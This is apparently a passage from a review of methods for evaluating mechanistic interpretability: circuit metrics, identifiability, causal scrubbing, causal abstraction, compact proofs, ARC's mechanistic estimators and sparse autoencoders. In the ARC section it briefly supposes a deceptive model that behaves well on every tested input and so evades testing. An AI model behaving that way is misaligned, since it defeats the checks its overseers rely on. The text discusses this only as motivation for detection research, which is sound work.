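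Miller and colleagues concluded that the method of ablation partly defines the task. Explaining why GPT-2 outputs a name at all requires zero ablation, while explaining only the choice between two names requires mean ablation. This argument is persuasive for the choice of replacement value but less so for the order of averaging, because asking how a model picks a name doesn't determine that order. Their advice to describe the whole procedure applies in both cases.

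Even when researchers describe their procedure, the circuit with the best score may not be the right one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same search method and found that a worse circuit sometimes scored higher on faithfulness than a better one. How often this happened depended on the type of intervention.

### Stricter tests

A score also needs a threshold, and Wang and colleagues had not said whether 87 per cent was enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the criteria with statistical tests that a circuit can pass or fail:

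- **Equivalence**: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse.
- **Independence**: with the circuit removed, the rest of the model should perform in a way that is unrelated to how well the full model does.
- **Minimality**: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a randomly added path.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
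|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled from programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater number (the war example) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits show that a circuit can pass the tests. Failing them does not make the other circuits worthless, and Shi and colleagues stress that those circuits are far from random parts of the model.

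The IOI circuit failed minimality here after passing a test of the same name in 2022, mainly because the definitions differ. Wang and colleagues counted a head as necessary if it mattered after other heads were removed. Shi and colleagues removed one connection and left the rest of the circuit in place. In the toy network, the circuit of *a*, *s* and *b* passes the older test and fails the newer one because either copy can replace the other. A circuit that includes every backup for completeness will therefore tend to look non-minimal by the newer definition.

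### Many explanations for one network

All these tests apply to one proposed circuit at a time. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many other explanations would also pass. They call an explanation identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same criteria. The term comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data allow only one value for it.

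One study trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to search exhaustively. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

One approach was to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for consistent ways to read each neuron as a logical operation. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. This neuron computes "A or B" with a cutoff of 0.5 and "A and B" with a cutoff of 1.5. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

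The other approach was to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps under intervention, a test based on the theory of causal abstraction. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical operations at once lowered these numbers, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but not to one. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

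These figures partly reflect a lenient test, since the 85 circuits only had to give the right outputs. Wang and colleagues would have rejected some of them as incomplete or not minimal. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest circuit still did not narrow them to one. The toy network shows why, since the circuits *a* with *b* and *s* with *b* are equally simple.

It was unclear whether language models had the same problem until Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) returned to the IOI task in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections that appeared in either. Removing either circuit reduced the rest of the model to guessing, so each was complete by the usual test, even though the removal left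 more than 90 per cent of the other circuit in place. Twenty such circuits had only 11 connections in common.

Here too, circuits varied less under a stricter test. With one search method, two circuits could overlap by as little as 6 per cent when the test only required them to favour the right name. The lowest overlap was 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

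Circuits also vary with the search method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured the overlap between circuits on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.23 for circuits that two different methods found for the same task, and 0.56 for circuits that one method found for two different tasks. In that comparison, a circuit's contents depended more on the method than on the task.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reached the more reassuring conclusion that two lists of connections can describe the same computation. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but each worked on the other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits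 recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. The researchers also confirmed that their tests could detect a real difference, using small transformers trained to follow two different rules.

This answers part of the objection from Méloux and colleagues, who counted the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. It does not address cases such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", which reach the same result through different intermediate steps. The copying task may also be unusually uniform. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit for recalling the first item in a prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93, but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item.

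### Dead salmon and statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance, as was common at the time. The group behind the XOR experiments used this story in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) to argue that their field needs a similar correction. They trained a probe on a language model with random weights, and it could still predict to some extent whether film reviews were positive. Other researchers have applied saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches to random networks and also obtained convincing results.

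The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions the explanation must answer, what form it may take and how they measure its errors. They should then report how uncertain the result is and test it against a specific alternative, such as the hypothesis that a network with random weights would do as well. Such a test can require little computation. If a method scores higher on the trained network than on all 20 randomised copies, the probability of that happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent.

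Such a test would catch a dead salmon but would not choose among the 85 XOR circuits, because they all describe a network that really computes XOR. More data would not help either if the explanations fit equally well. The paper recommends testing the network in more ways. In the toy network, the circuits *a* with *b*, *s* with *b*, and all three together predict the same output without intervention. Removing *a* rules out the first circuit, because the output stays at 3, and removing *s* rules out the second. If several explanations pass every test, researchers should report all of them rather than just the one their software happened to return.

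This standard is demanding, but the paper exempts exploratory work that only aims to produce hypotheses. It also lets researchers choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, as long as they disclose the choice.

### Do several explanations matter?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that a single explanation may not be needed. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and nobody has to decide which is true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that different purposes call for different explanations, and adds that once researchers choose a purpose, how well an explanation serves it is a matter of fact.

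The reply works well for some disagreements about the IOI circuit, such as whether it should include the decision to output a name. It works less well for the XOR networks, because all the explanations there had the same purpose and met the same criteria. The circuit of *a* and *b* is as good as any of them for predicting the toy network's output. But if that output were harmful, a developer who trusted the circuit and removed *a* would find that the network still produced it. Completeness may therefore matter more than faithfulness for safety work that edits or disables parts of a model.

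### What later researchers kept

Researchers have kept the three criteria but changed how they test for them. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists the criteria as the standard way to evaluate circuits, and researchers were still applying them to new circuits in November 2026.

Faithfulness is the criterion researchers most often turn into a single score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the formula from Marks and colleagues, with average values as replacements. Researchers have often treated minimality as sparsity, which only requires a circuit to have few parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee by deleting components until the circuit cannot lose any more and remain faithful. In the toy network, this would still produce either *a* with *b* or *s*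 with *b*, depending on the order of deletion.

Completeness has changed the most. Marks and colleagues remove the circuit from the model and apply the faithfulness formula to what is left, which should score zero. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) also tests completeness by removing the whole circuit, partly because testing a sample of smaller sets can be unreliable. Removing the whole circuit takes much less computation than searching through millions of sets. It also detects the spare copy in the toy network, where the output is still 2 out of 3 after *a* and *b* are removed.

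But removing the whole circuit at once can miss a backup that depends on part of the circuit. Suppose *a*, *b* and the backup *s* all equal 1, and the output is *b* multiplied by the larger of *a* and *s*. Removing *a* and *b* together would give 0, so the circuit of *a* and *b* would look complete. Removing only *a* would leave the full network's output at 1 but reduce the circuit's output to 0, because the circuit doesn't include *s*. The 2022 test would find this if its search tried removing *a* alone. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures completeness only for a model whose correct circuit is known, because the calculation is otherwise impractical.

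The choice of ablation also remains a problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that replacing neurons with zeros and replacing them with values from other prompts led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, reports results for more than one kind of replacement. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60 per cent of the model's margin in favour of the right answer. Enlarging it to 189 heads raised the margin above the intact model's, from 0.55 to 0.89 on one kind of label, but the larger circuit was no longer sparse.

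## Formal tests of whether an explanation is correct

A circuit lists the components that matter for a task, but its faithfulness score does not test whether a researcher is right about what each component computes. Several groups have tried to define mathematically what a correct explanation is. Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction test whether parts of a network play the roles a researcher assigned them. Compact proofs and mechanistic estimates measure how much someone can work out about the network's behaviour using the explanation.

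### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to derive the test of an explanation from the explanation. It required a hypothesis in three parts: a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a list of which parts of the two graphs correspond.

In their illustration, a model receives three numbers and should report whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that activation A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second number, and D combines them, while the third number and another activation, C, don't matter. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is greater than 3 both times, so if the hypothesis is right, A's value on one input can replace its value on the other without hurting the model's performance. The hypothesis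 doesn't allow the same swap for B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. It allows C's value to come from any input.

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run:

1. Pick a random input and start at the model's output.
2. For each important part that feeds into the current one, pick another random input on which the simpler graph gives that part the same value.
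3. For the unimportant parts, use activations from any random input.
4. Repeat this for whatever feeds into each important part, back to the start of the model.
5. Average the performance over many runs and compare it with the intact model's.

The researchers preferred these replacements to zeros and averages because they wanted to test whether an activation carries relevant information, not whether the model could work without it. Averages also remove variation that the model may rely on. In the toy network, if *b* is 0 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half, its average is 0.5, a value that *b* never takes.

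One of their test cases was a small transformer that checks whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. They believed that two attention heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones, while a third head checks that none closes before it opens. They measured recovered performance on a scale where the intact model scores 100 per cent and a model judged against shuffled labels scores 0. The hypothesis recovered 88 per cent when they added an account of where the first two heads get their information, 84 per cent when they added an account of the third head instead, and 72 per cent with both. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more chances to fail, which makes scores hard to compare unless the hypotheses are equally specific.

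The usual simple account of induction heads turned out to leave out much of the mechanism. In a transformer with two layers of attention heads, it recovered only 35 per cent of performance on text where repetition was likely to help. The researchers raised this to 86 per cent with an account that let the induction heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, added further routes for information about the current token, and treated three earlier heads as a special case.

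Redwood Research also listed ways the test can fail. It cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data, so it would not reveal whether the neuron in the translation example detects men or doctors. It can also give too high a score to a hypothesis that leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. The researchers suggested letting an opponent add details to a hypothesis to see whether the score drops.

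Few people adopted causal scrubbing. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, one of its creators, still considered its measure the most reasonable available but saw little follow-up work. He thought the method was tedious to implement and made explanations look bad, and that its creators had not convinced others that a bad score meant an unfaithful explanation. Another researcher replied that it had confirmed explanations of some very small models, including ones that do modular arithmetic. Redwood Research stopped doing interpretability research a few months after publishing the method, partly because of the results. Causal scrubbing made results harder to produce, while the techniques adopted by the cancer researchers Fujimura studied had made them easier to produce.

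### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing mostly swaps activations that should be equivalent and checks that nothing changes. Causal abstraction also allows swaps between activations that should differ and predicts exactly how the output will change. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents this approach as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

The researcher has to specify an algorithm with named variables and map those variables to the network's activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

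Suppose a network adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The proposed algorithm computes the partial sum *x* + *y* and then adds *z*. The researcher believes that an activation *p* holds the partial sum. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 4, 5, 6 and saves *p*, then runs it on 1, 2, 3 and overwrites *p* with the saved value. In the algorithm, the partial sum changes from 3 to 9 while *z* remains 3, so the output should be 12. The table shows the results for two networks that both add correctly.

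| Network | *p* and *q* on 1, 2, 3 | *p* on 4, 5, 6 | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = *x* + *y*, *q* = *z* | 3 and 3 | 9 | 9 + 3 = **12** |
| *p* = *x*, *q* = *y* + *z* | 1 and 5 | 4 | 4 + 5 = **9** |

The first network passes and the second fails, although their normal outputs look the same. This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Ordinary activation patching shows whether an activation affects the output, while this measure also tests whether the effect is the one the algorithm predicts.

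Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation of the activations that gives new directions, each combining several neurons. Researchers then swap values along one or more of these directions and rotate back.

Rotation makes the method more useful, but it also lets wrong explanations pass. Suppose a third network stores *x*, *y* and *z* separately and adds all three in one step. Up to scaling, a rotation can turn these into *x* + *y*, *x* − *y* and *z*. On 1, 2, 3 the rotated values are 3, −1 and 3. Replacing the first with 9 and rotating back gives 4, 5 and 3. The network adds these up to 12, which equals 9 + 3, so it passes the test for "add *x* and *y* first" although it never adds those two first. A different rotation would make it pass for "add *y* and *z* first". Méloux and colleagues ran into the same problem when they found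 matches for two different algorithms in a network trained on XOR.

Researchers have studied larger models with causal abstraction than with any other formal test. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, an early version from 2020 helped explain how transformers handle negation when judging whether one sentence follows from another, and later work extended the method to computer vision. In 2023, Wu and colleagues used distributed alignment search to study how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, decides whether a price lies within a range. The Stanford AI Lab points out that somebody still has to propose the right algorithm, or the search may miss a structure that the network contains.

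### Maps that fit almost anything

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction the test means very little, because a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
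- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for modern networks. The addition network that stores *x* and *y* + *z* breaks the second condition, since a stored sum of 5 could come from 2 + 3 or 1 + 4, so no map can recover *x* + *y*. But if the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, compute any variable in the algorithm, and produce new activations that make the network give the desired answer. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve the input and respond to the new activations.

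A proof that such a map exists does not show that it can be learned from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps and tested them on new examples. One experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the IOI task, where the model must pick the right one of two names. The algorithm's single variable recorded the order of the names.

| Pythia model | Could it do the task? | Accuracy with a flexible map |
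|---|---|---|
| Random weights, all sizes | No | 100% |
| Trained, 31 and 70 million parameters | No | Lower, but the algorithm still fitted |
| Trained, 160 and 410 million parameters | Yes | Near-perfect |

A model with random weights cannot identify the correct name, so a perfect score for it must come mainly from the map. On a simpler yes-or-no task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, flexible maps scored above 80 per cent on a small random network. With linear maps, the algorithm's variables had seemed easy to find in the first layers of the trained network and hard to find in the third, a pattern that researchers had treated as informative. With flexible maps, the variables were easy to find in every layer.

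The flexible maps did not fit every proposed algorithm. On the equality task, one stayed near 50 per cent whichever kind of map the researchers used, and they suspected that even their flexible map was too small to fit it. So the test can still reject an algorithm in practice, but the reason may be the map's limited capacity rather than anything about the network.

One reply is to allow only simple maps. With a linear map, the largest Pythia model came close to a perfect score only after training, at roughly the stage when it learned the task. This suggests that linear maps measure something about the model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of permitted maps as part of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It also reports that nobody had found a variable in a pretrained large language model that affects its behaviour and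 has a non-linear encoding. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences encode symbols in a clearly non-linear way.

The lack of non-linear examples in large models is only moderately reassuring, because most researchers have searched for linear ones. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to the earlier dispute about probes, in which researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be. Researchers have no accepted rule for how complex a map should be either. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a comparison with random networks, which would help show how much of a score comes from the map.

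### Compact proofs

A map between a network and an explanation can hide computation that the network does not do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by counting that computation and judging an explanation by whether it leads to a short proof that the model performs well.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" describes 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running such a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves how accurate it is, but this requires no understanding of the model and would be infeasible for one that reads long texts. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no work. An explanation should make it possible to prove a high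 accuracy with little work.

The researchers inspected the weights and found that the attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the next smaller number, and copies what it attends to. They turned this explanation into proofs by assuming the worst possible value for everything it doesn't explain.

The toy network shows how this saves work. Suppose *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, and the network should detect whether *a* is 1 by checking whether 2*a* + *b* is above 1.5. A researcher who understands *a* but not *b* can reason that 2*a* + *b* is at least 2 when *a* is 1 and at most 1 when *a* is 0, whatever *b* is. Two checks, one for each value of *a*, cover all four inputs and prove the network is always right.

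Gross and colleagues created 102 ways to construct a proof and applied them to all 151 models. These three show the main trade-off:

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it checks every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The model's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the account of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |

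The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points weaker. It works because a model of this kind must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers. The third proof saves more work, but its guarantee is much weaker because the real models deviate slightly from the explanation.

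The researchers also found some evidence that the guarantee depends on how faithful the explanation is. Some proofs treated the head's attention as depending only on the size of a number. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was usually tighter for models that fit this pattern more closely. Even in the clearest case, though, closeness of fit accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation in tightness between models.

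A weak guarantee does not always mean that the explanation is bad. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the model separately, the combined error stayed small in practice, but they could not prove that the separate errors would not add up. Suppose the toy network had two more unexplained activations that can each be 1, and its output were 2*a* plus all three. If no more than one of the three is ever 1 at once, the network still works perfectly. A proof that does not use this fact has to allow for a total of 3 when *a* is 0, which is above the threshold, so it cannot guarantee that the network is right in those cases. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't accumulate, which would make the problem worse in models with many layers.

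Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs because researchers can use them to grade an explanation produced by any other method, and the grades favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. Jaburi had contributed to one of the original proofs and worked on a follow-up, so the recommendation comes partly from inside the project. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs gave no new kind of insight into the models. They suggest dealing with the accumulating errors by replacing the worst case with a reasoned estimate of the typical case.

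### Estimates that compete with sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that had funded the work on compact proofs, focused its own research on such estimates. It wants to measure how often a model would do something catastrophic. The usual method is to run the model on random inputs and count the failures, but this doesn't work if failures are too rare to appear in the sample.

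Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, published in 2025, gives a simplified example in which an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition has a probability of one in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophic output is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating that probability directly by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately would take about 3 million.

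The researchers turned this idea into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Averaging a network's outputs over *N* random inputs estimates its mean output with an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by *N*. According to the conjecture, every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of parameters, that lets a "mechanistic" estimator achieve an error at least as low in about the same computing time.

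For the toy network, suppose *a* is 1 on half of all inputs, *b* is 1 on a quarter of them, and the two are independent. A researcher can then calculate the average output from the formula, without running the network, as 2 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25. The variance is about 1.19, so an average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.11.

An explanation could pass a test just by containing the answer. To prevent this, the Alignment Research Center requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. The word "mechanistic" is meant to exclude sampling under a different name. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, a rough argument suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should still use 0 for the other 924 inputs, which gives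 an average of 100/1,024, or about 0.1, unless the explanation includes a structural reason why those inputs also produce 1.

Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Winer describes it roughly as never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, in the whole model or any part of it. A deceptive model might behave well on every tested input, so a method that follows this rule of thumb could in principle catch what testing misses.

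The first results are for untrained networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes an algorithm that uses a random network's weights to track how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation and sometimes reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run, because the researchers had not adapted it to their hardware. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* adds estimators for some purely mathematical problems. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) then invited outsiders to improve on the results for random networks with eight hidden layers, offering at least $100,000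 in prizes.

Training makes the problem much harder, because it creates structure that the current algorithm does not track. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of tiny trained models to show how much remains to be explained. Many of them are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest model that the organisation more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers still do not fully understand a 432-parameter model, despite a lot of work. In Hilton's view, even matching the accuracy of sampling on that model would be a major breakthrough.

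Hilton uses a stricter and unusually precise standard for full understanding, called surprise accounting. It measures, in bits, how surprising the model's performance remains given the explanation, including any coincidences the explanation relies on. For a full explanation, this total should be no greater than the amount of selection that produced the model. If a model was the best of 1,024 random candidates, for instance, selection accounts for 10 bits, so a full explanation may leave at most 10 bits of surprise.

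The summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle might lead to a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. One attempt at such a definition failed in December 2026. The researchers had conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling slightly, but by enough to keep the sum of its squared errors over all sample sizes finite. For sampling, the sum is infinite because the squared errors shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If the conjecture had been true, AI systems could have searched for estimators with this precisely defined property, without anyone having to judge what counts as mechanistic.

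In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean. The counterexample disproves one version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires estimators to do as well as sampling. The proposed property was also flawed as a definition, because methods that spread their sample inputs evenly often have it too, even though they are not mechanistic.

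Hilton and colleagues spent about a person-year on the conjecture and now consider this a strategic mistake, mainly because they should have expected that AI systems would soon be able to settle it. But the conjecture was precise enough for somebody to refute, an advantage over a term that experts apply by intuition.

### What the tests demand and who uses them

| Test | What a good explanation must do | Largest models so far | Main users |
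|---|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | Identify which activations can be exchanged without harm | GPT-2 small, with mediocre results | Redwood Research until it left the field; a few people studying tiny models |
| Causal abstraction | Predict the output after swaps between inputs | Language models with billions of parameters | Several university groups |
| Compact proofs | Shorten the proof of a good guarantee | Transformers with one layer in the 2024 study | Its creators and a few follow-up projects |
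| Mechanistic estimates | Predict average behaviour as accurately as sampling at a similar cost | Random networks with about 590,000 weights, in ARC's contest; far smaller trained ones | ARC and entrants to its contest |

The sizes are not directly comparable, because the tests cover different amounts of a model's behaviour. The study of Alpaca had to explain only how the model did one narrow task. A compact proof has to cover every possible input, and surprise accounting has to cover the model's whole performance on its task. This probably helps explain why causal abstraction spread further. A researcher can apply it to part of a large model and get a respectable score, whereas a partial explanation of a large language model earns almost no credit under compact proofs or mechanistic estimates.

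None of the four tests became a general standard. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) found that most interpretability studies still used improvised evaluations and shared no theoretical foundation. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that the field's standards were still evolving.

The groups did learn from each other. Redwood's researchers said ARC's work on reasoning without full proofs strongly influenced causal scrubbing. The study of compact proofs compared its worst-case replacements to ordinary ablation. Its trouble with accumulating errors is also a good reason to use estimates, as ARC does. Sutter and colleagues could prove their theorem because earlier researchers had stated exactly what causal abstraction requires.

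The tests also differ on whether a person has to understand the explanation. Causal abstraction needs an algorithm that somebody has proposed. People usually write the hypotheses for causal scrubbing too, although its creators hoped that programs might search for them. The Alignment Research Center expects its explanations to be as long as the network's list of parameters and perhaps as unreadable. An estimator would use them to calculate how often the model fails. That would be enough for a developer who only needs to know whether the risk is acceptably low, but not for an engineer who needs to know which part of the model to repair.

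## Sparse autoencoders: success by proxy measures

Early circuit research mostly explained behaviour with a network's built-in parts, such as attention heads. Many researchers suspected that these parts, and neurons in particular, were the wrong units of analysis. From 2023 they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for better ones. Nobody knows the correct units of a real language model, so they judged SAEs mainly by scores that were easy to compute.

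### Superposition and the search for features

Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active tells a researcher little about what the model is doing.

According to the superposition hypothesis, such neurons arise because features overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks. Overlapping features interfere with each other when they occur together, so the overlap works only if most features are rare.

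Suppose the toy network's activations *a* and *b* represent three topics. Sport sets *a* to 1, law sets *b* to 1, and music sets both to 1. Neuron *a* looks polysemantic because it responds to both sport and music, although each topic has its own pattern. However, a text about both sport and law produces the same activations as a text about music.

If neurons are the wrong units, features are the obvious replacement, but researchers used the word in at least four ways:

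| A feature is | In the example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A concept people recognise | The topic of music | A network may use information that people have no word for |
| A direction in activation space, which is a fixed ratio between activations | *a* and *b* in equal amounts | There are infinitely many directions, and most mean nothing |
| Whatever a method such as an SAE recovers | Any pattern the SAE finds | Another run may find other patterns |
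| A unit the network computes with | A pattern that later layers use | Finding out requires interventions, and the unit may not be a single direction |

Anthropic's researchers used the second definition, describing features as combinations of neuron activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) distinguished the unknown "network features" from the "dictionary features" that an SAE learns, and hoped the two would match. Barez and colleagues defined a feature as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and affects how the model expresses it. The matter was still open in October 2026, when *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* offered another account.

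If networks used human concepts, stored each as a direction, and SAEs recovered all of those directions, the four definitions would apply to the same things. Researchers who expected this had little reason to choose among the definitions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a second, simpler network that rewrites the activations from one place in a model. The version that Cunningham and colleagues used works as follows:

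1. **Input.** The researcher runs the model on a lot of text and collects its activations, for example from the residual stream at one layer. In one of their models, this gave 512 numbers per token.
2. **Encoder.** The SAE multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds learned constants and sets any negative results to zero.
3. **Sparse code.** The result contains one number for each item in the SAE's dictionary, and most of the numbers are zero. The dictionary usually has more items than the input has numbers.
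4. **Reconstruction.** Each dictionary item is a direction in activation space. The SAE multiplies every item by its number in the code and adds up the results, which should approximately reproduce the input.

Training adjusts the SAE to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = squared error of the reconstruction + α × sum of the numbers in the code

The first term rewards an accurate copy, the second rewards using few items, and the researcher chooses α to balance them. All dictionary items have length 1, because the SAE could otherwise lower the second term by making its items longer and its code smaller.

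Suppose the dictionary contains sport (1, 0), law (0, 1) and music (0.71, 0.71), and α is 0.1. For an input where *a* and *b* are both 1, these are some possible codes:

| Code | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport 1, law 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Music 1.41 | 0 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Music 1.36 | 0.003 | 0.136 | 0.139 |

The SAE does best by describing the input as music, even if the text was about sport and law. The penalty also pushes the feature's activation slightly below its accurate value, a bias known as shrinkage. A deeper problem arises when two features always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method that only tries to reconstruct activations can reliably separate them without extra assumptions.

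Researchers later tried to avoid shrinkage with new designs. Gated SAEs compute separately whether an item is active and how strongly. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the largest numbers in the code, often the top 32.

### What the scores measure

The simplest score is the number of active items per input. Fewer is better, provided that the reconstruction stays accurate.

A second score, loss recovered, measures how well the language model works when the reconstruction replaces its real activations. The loss is the language model's average error in predicting the next token. If the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstruction, and 8.0 with the activations set to zero, the reconstruction avoids 4.8 of the possible rise of 5.0, so it recovers 96 per cent.

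But a rise of 0.2 means that the model typically gives the right token about 18 per cent less probability. That may be a large drop in ability, because developers often need much more computation to reduce a good model's loss by that amount. The score looks high mainly because setting a whole layer's activations to zero raises the loss so much. If replacing the activations with their averages raised the loss only to 5.0, the same reconstruction would recover 90 per cent.

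The third score measures how well a description of an item's meaning predicts its activity. A language model reads passages that activate the item, writes the description, and uses it to predict how active the item will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In one of the dictionaries from Cunningham and colleagues, an item described as words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one described as legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. In later versions, the model has an easier task, such as predicting whether a passage activates the item at all.

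These scores are useful, but none of them shows that the network computes with the items in the dictionary. In the toy example, a dictionary with only sport and law, and no music, could still reconstruct every input perfectly.

### From small models to commercial ones

SAEs are based on an older idea, sparse coding, which the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images.

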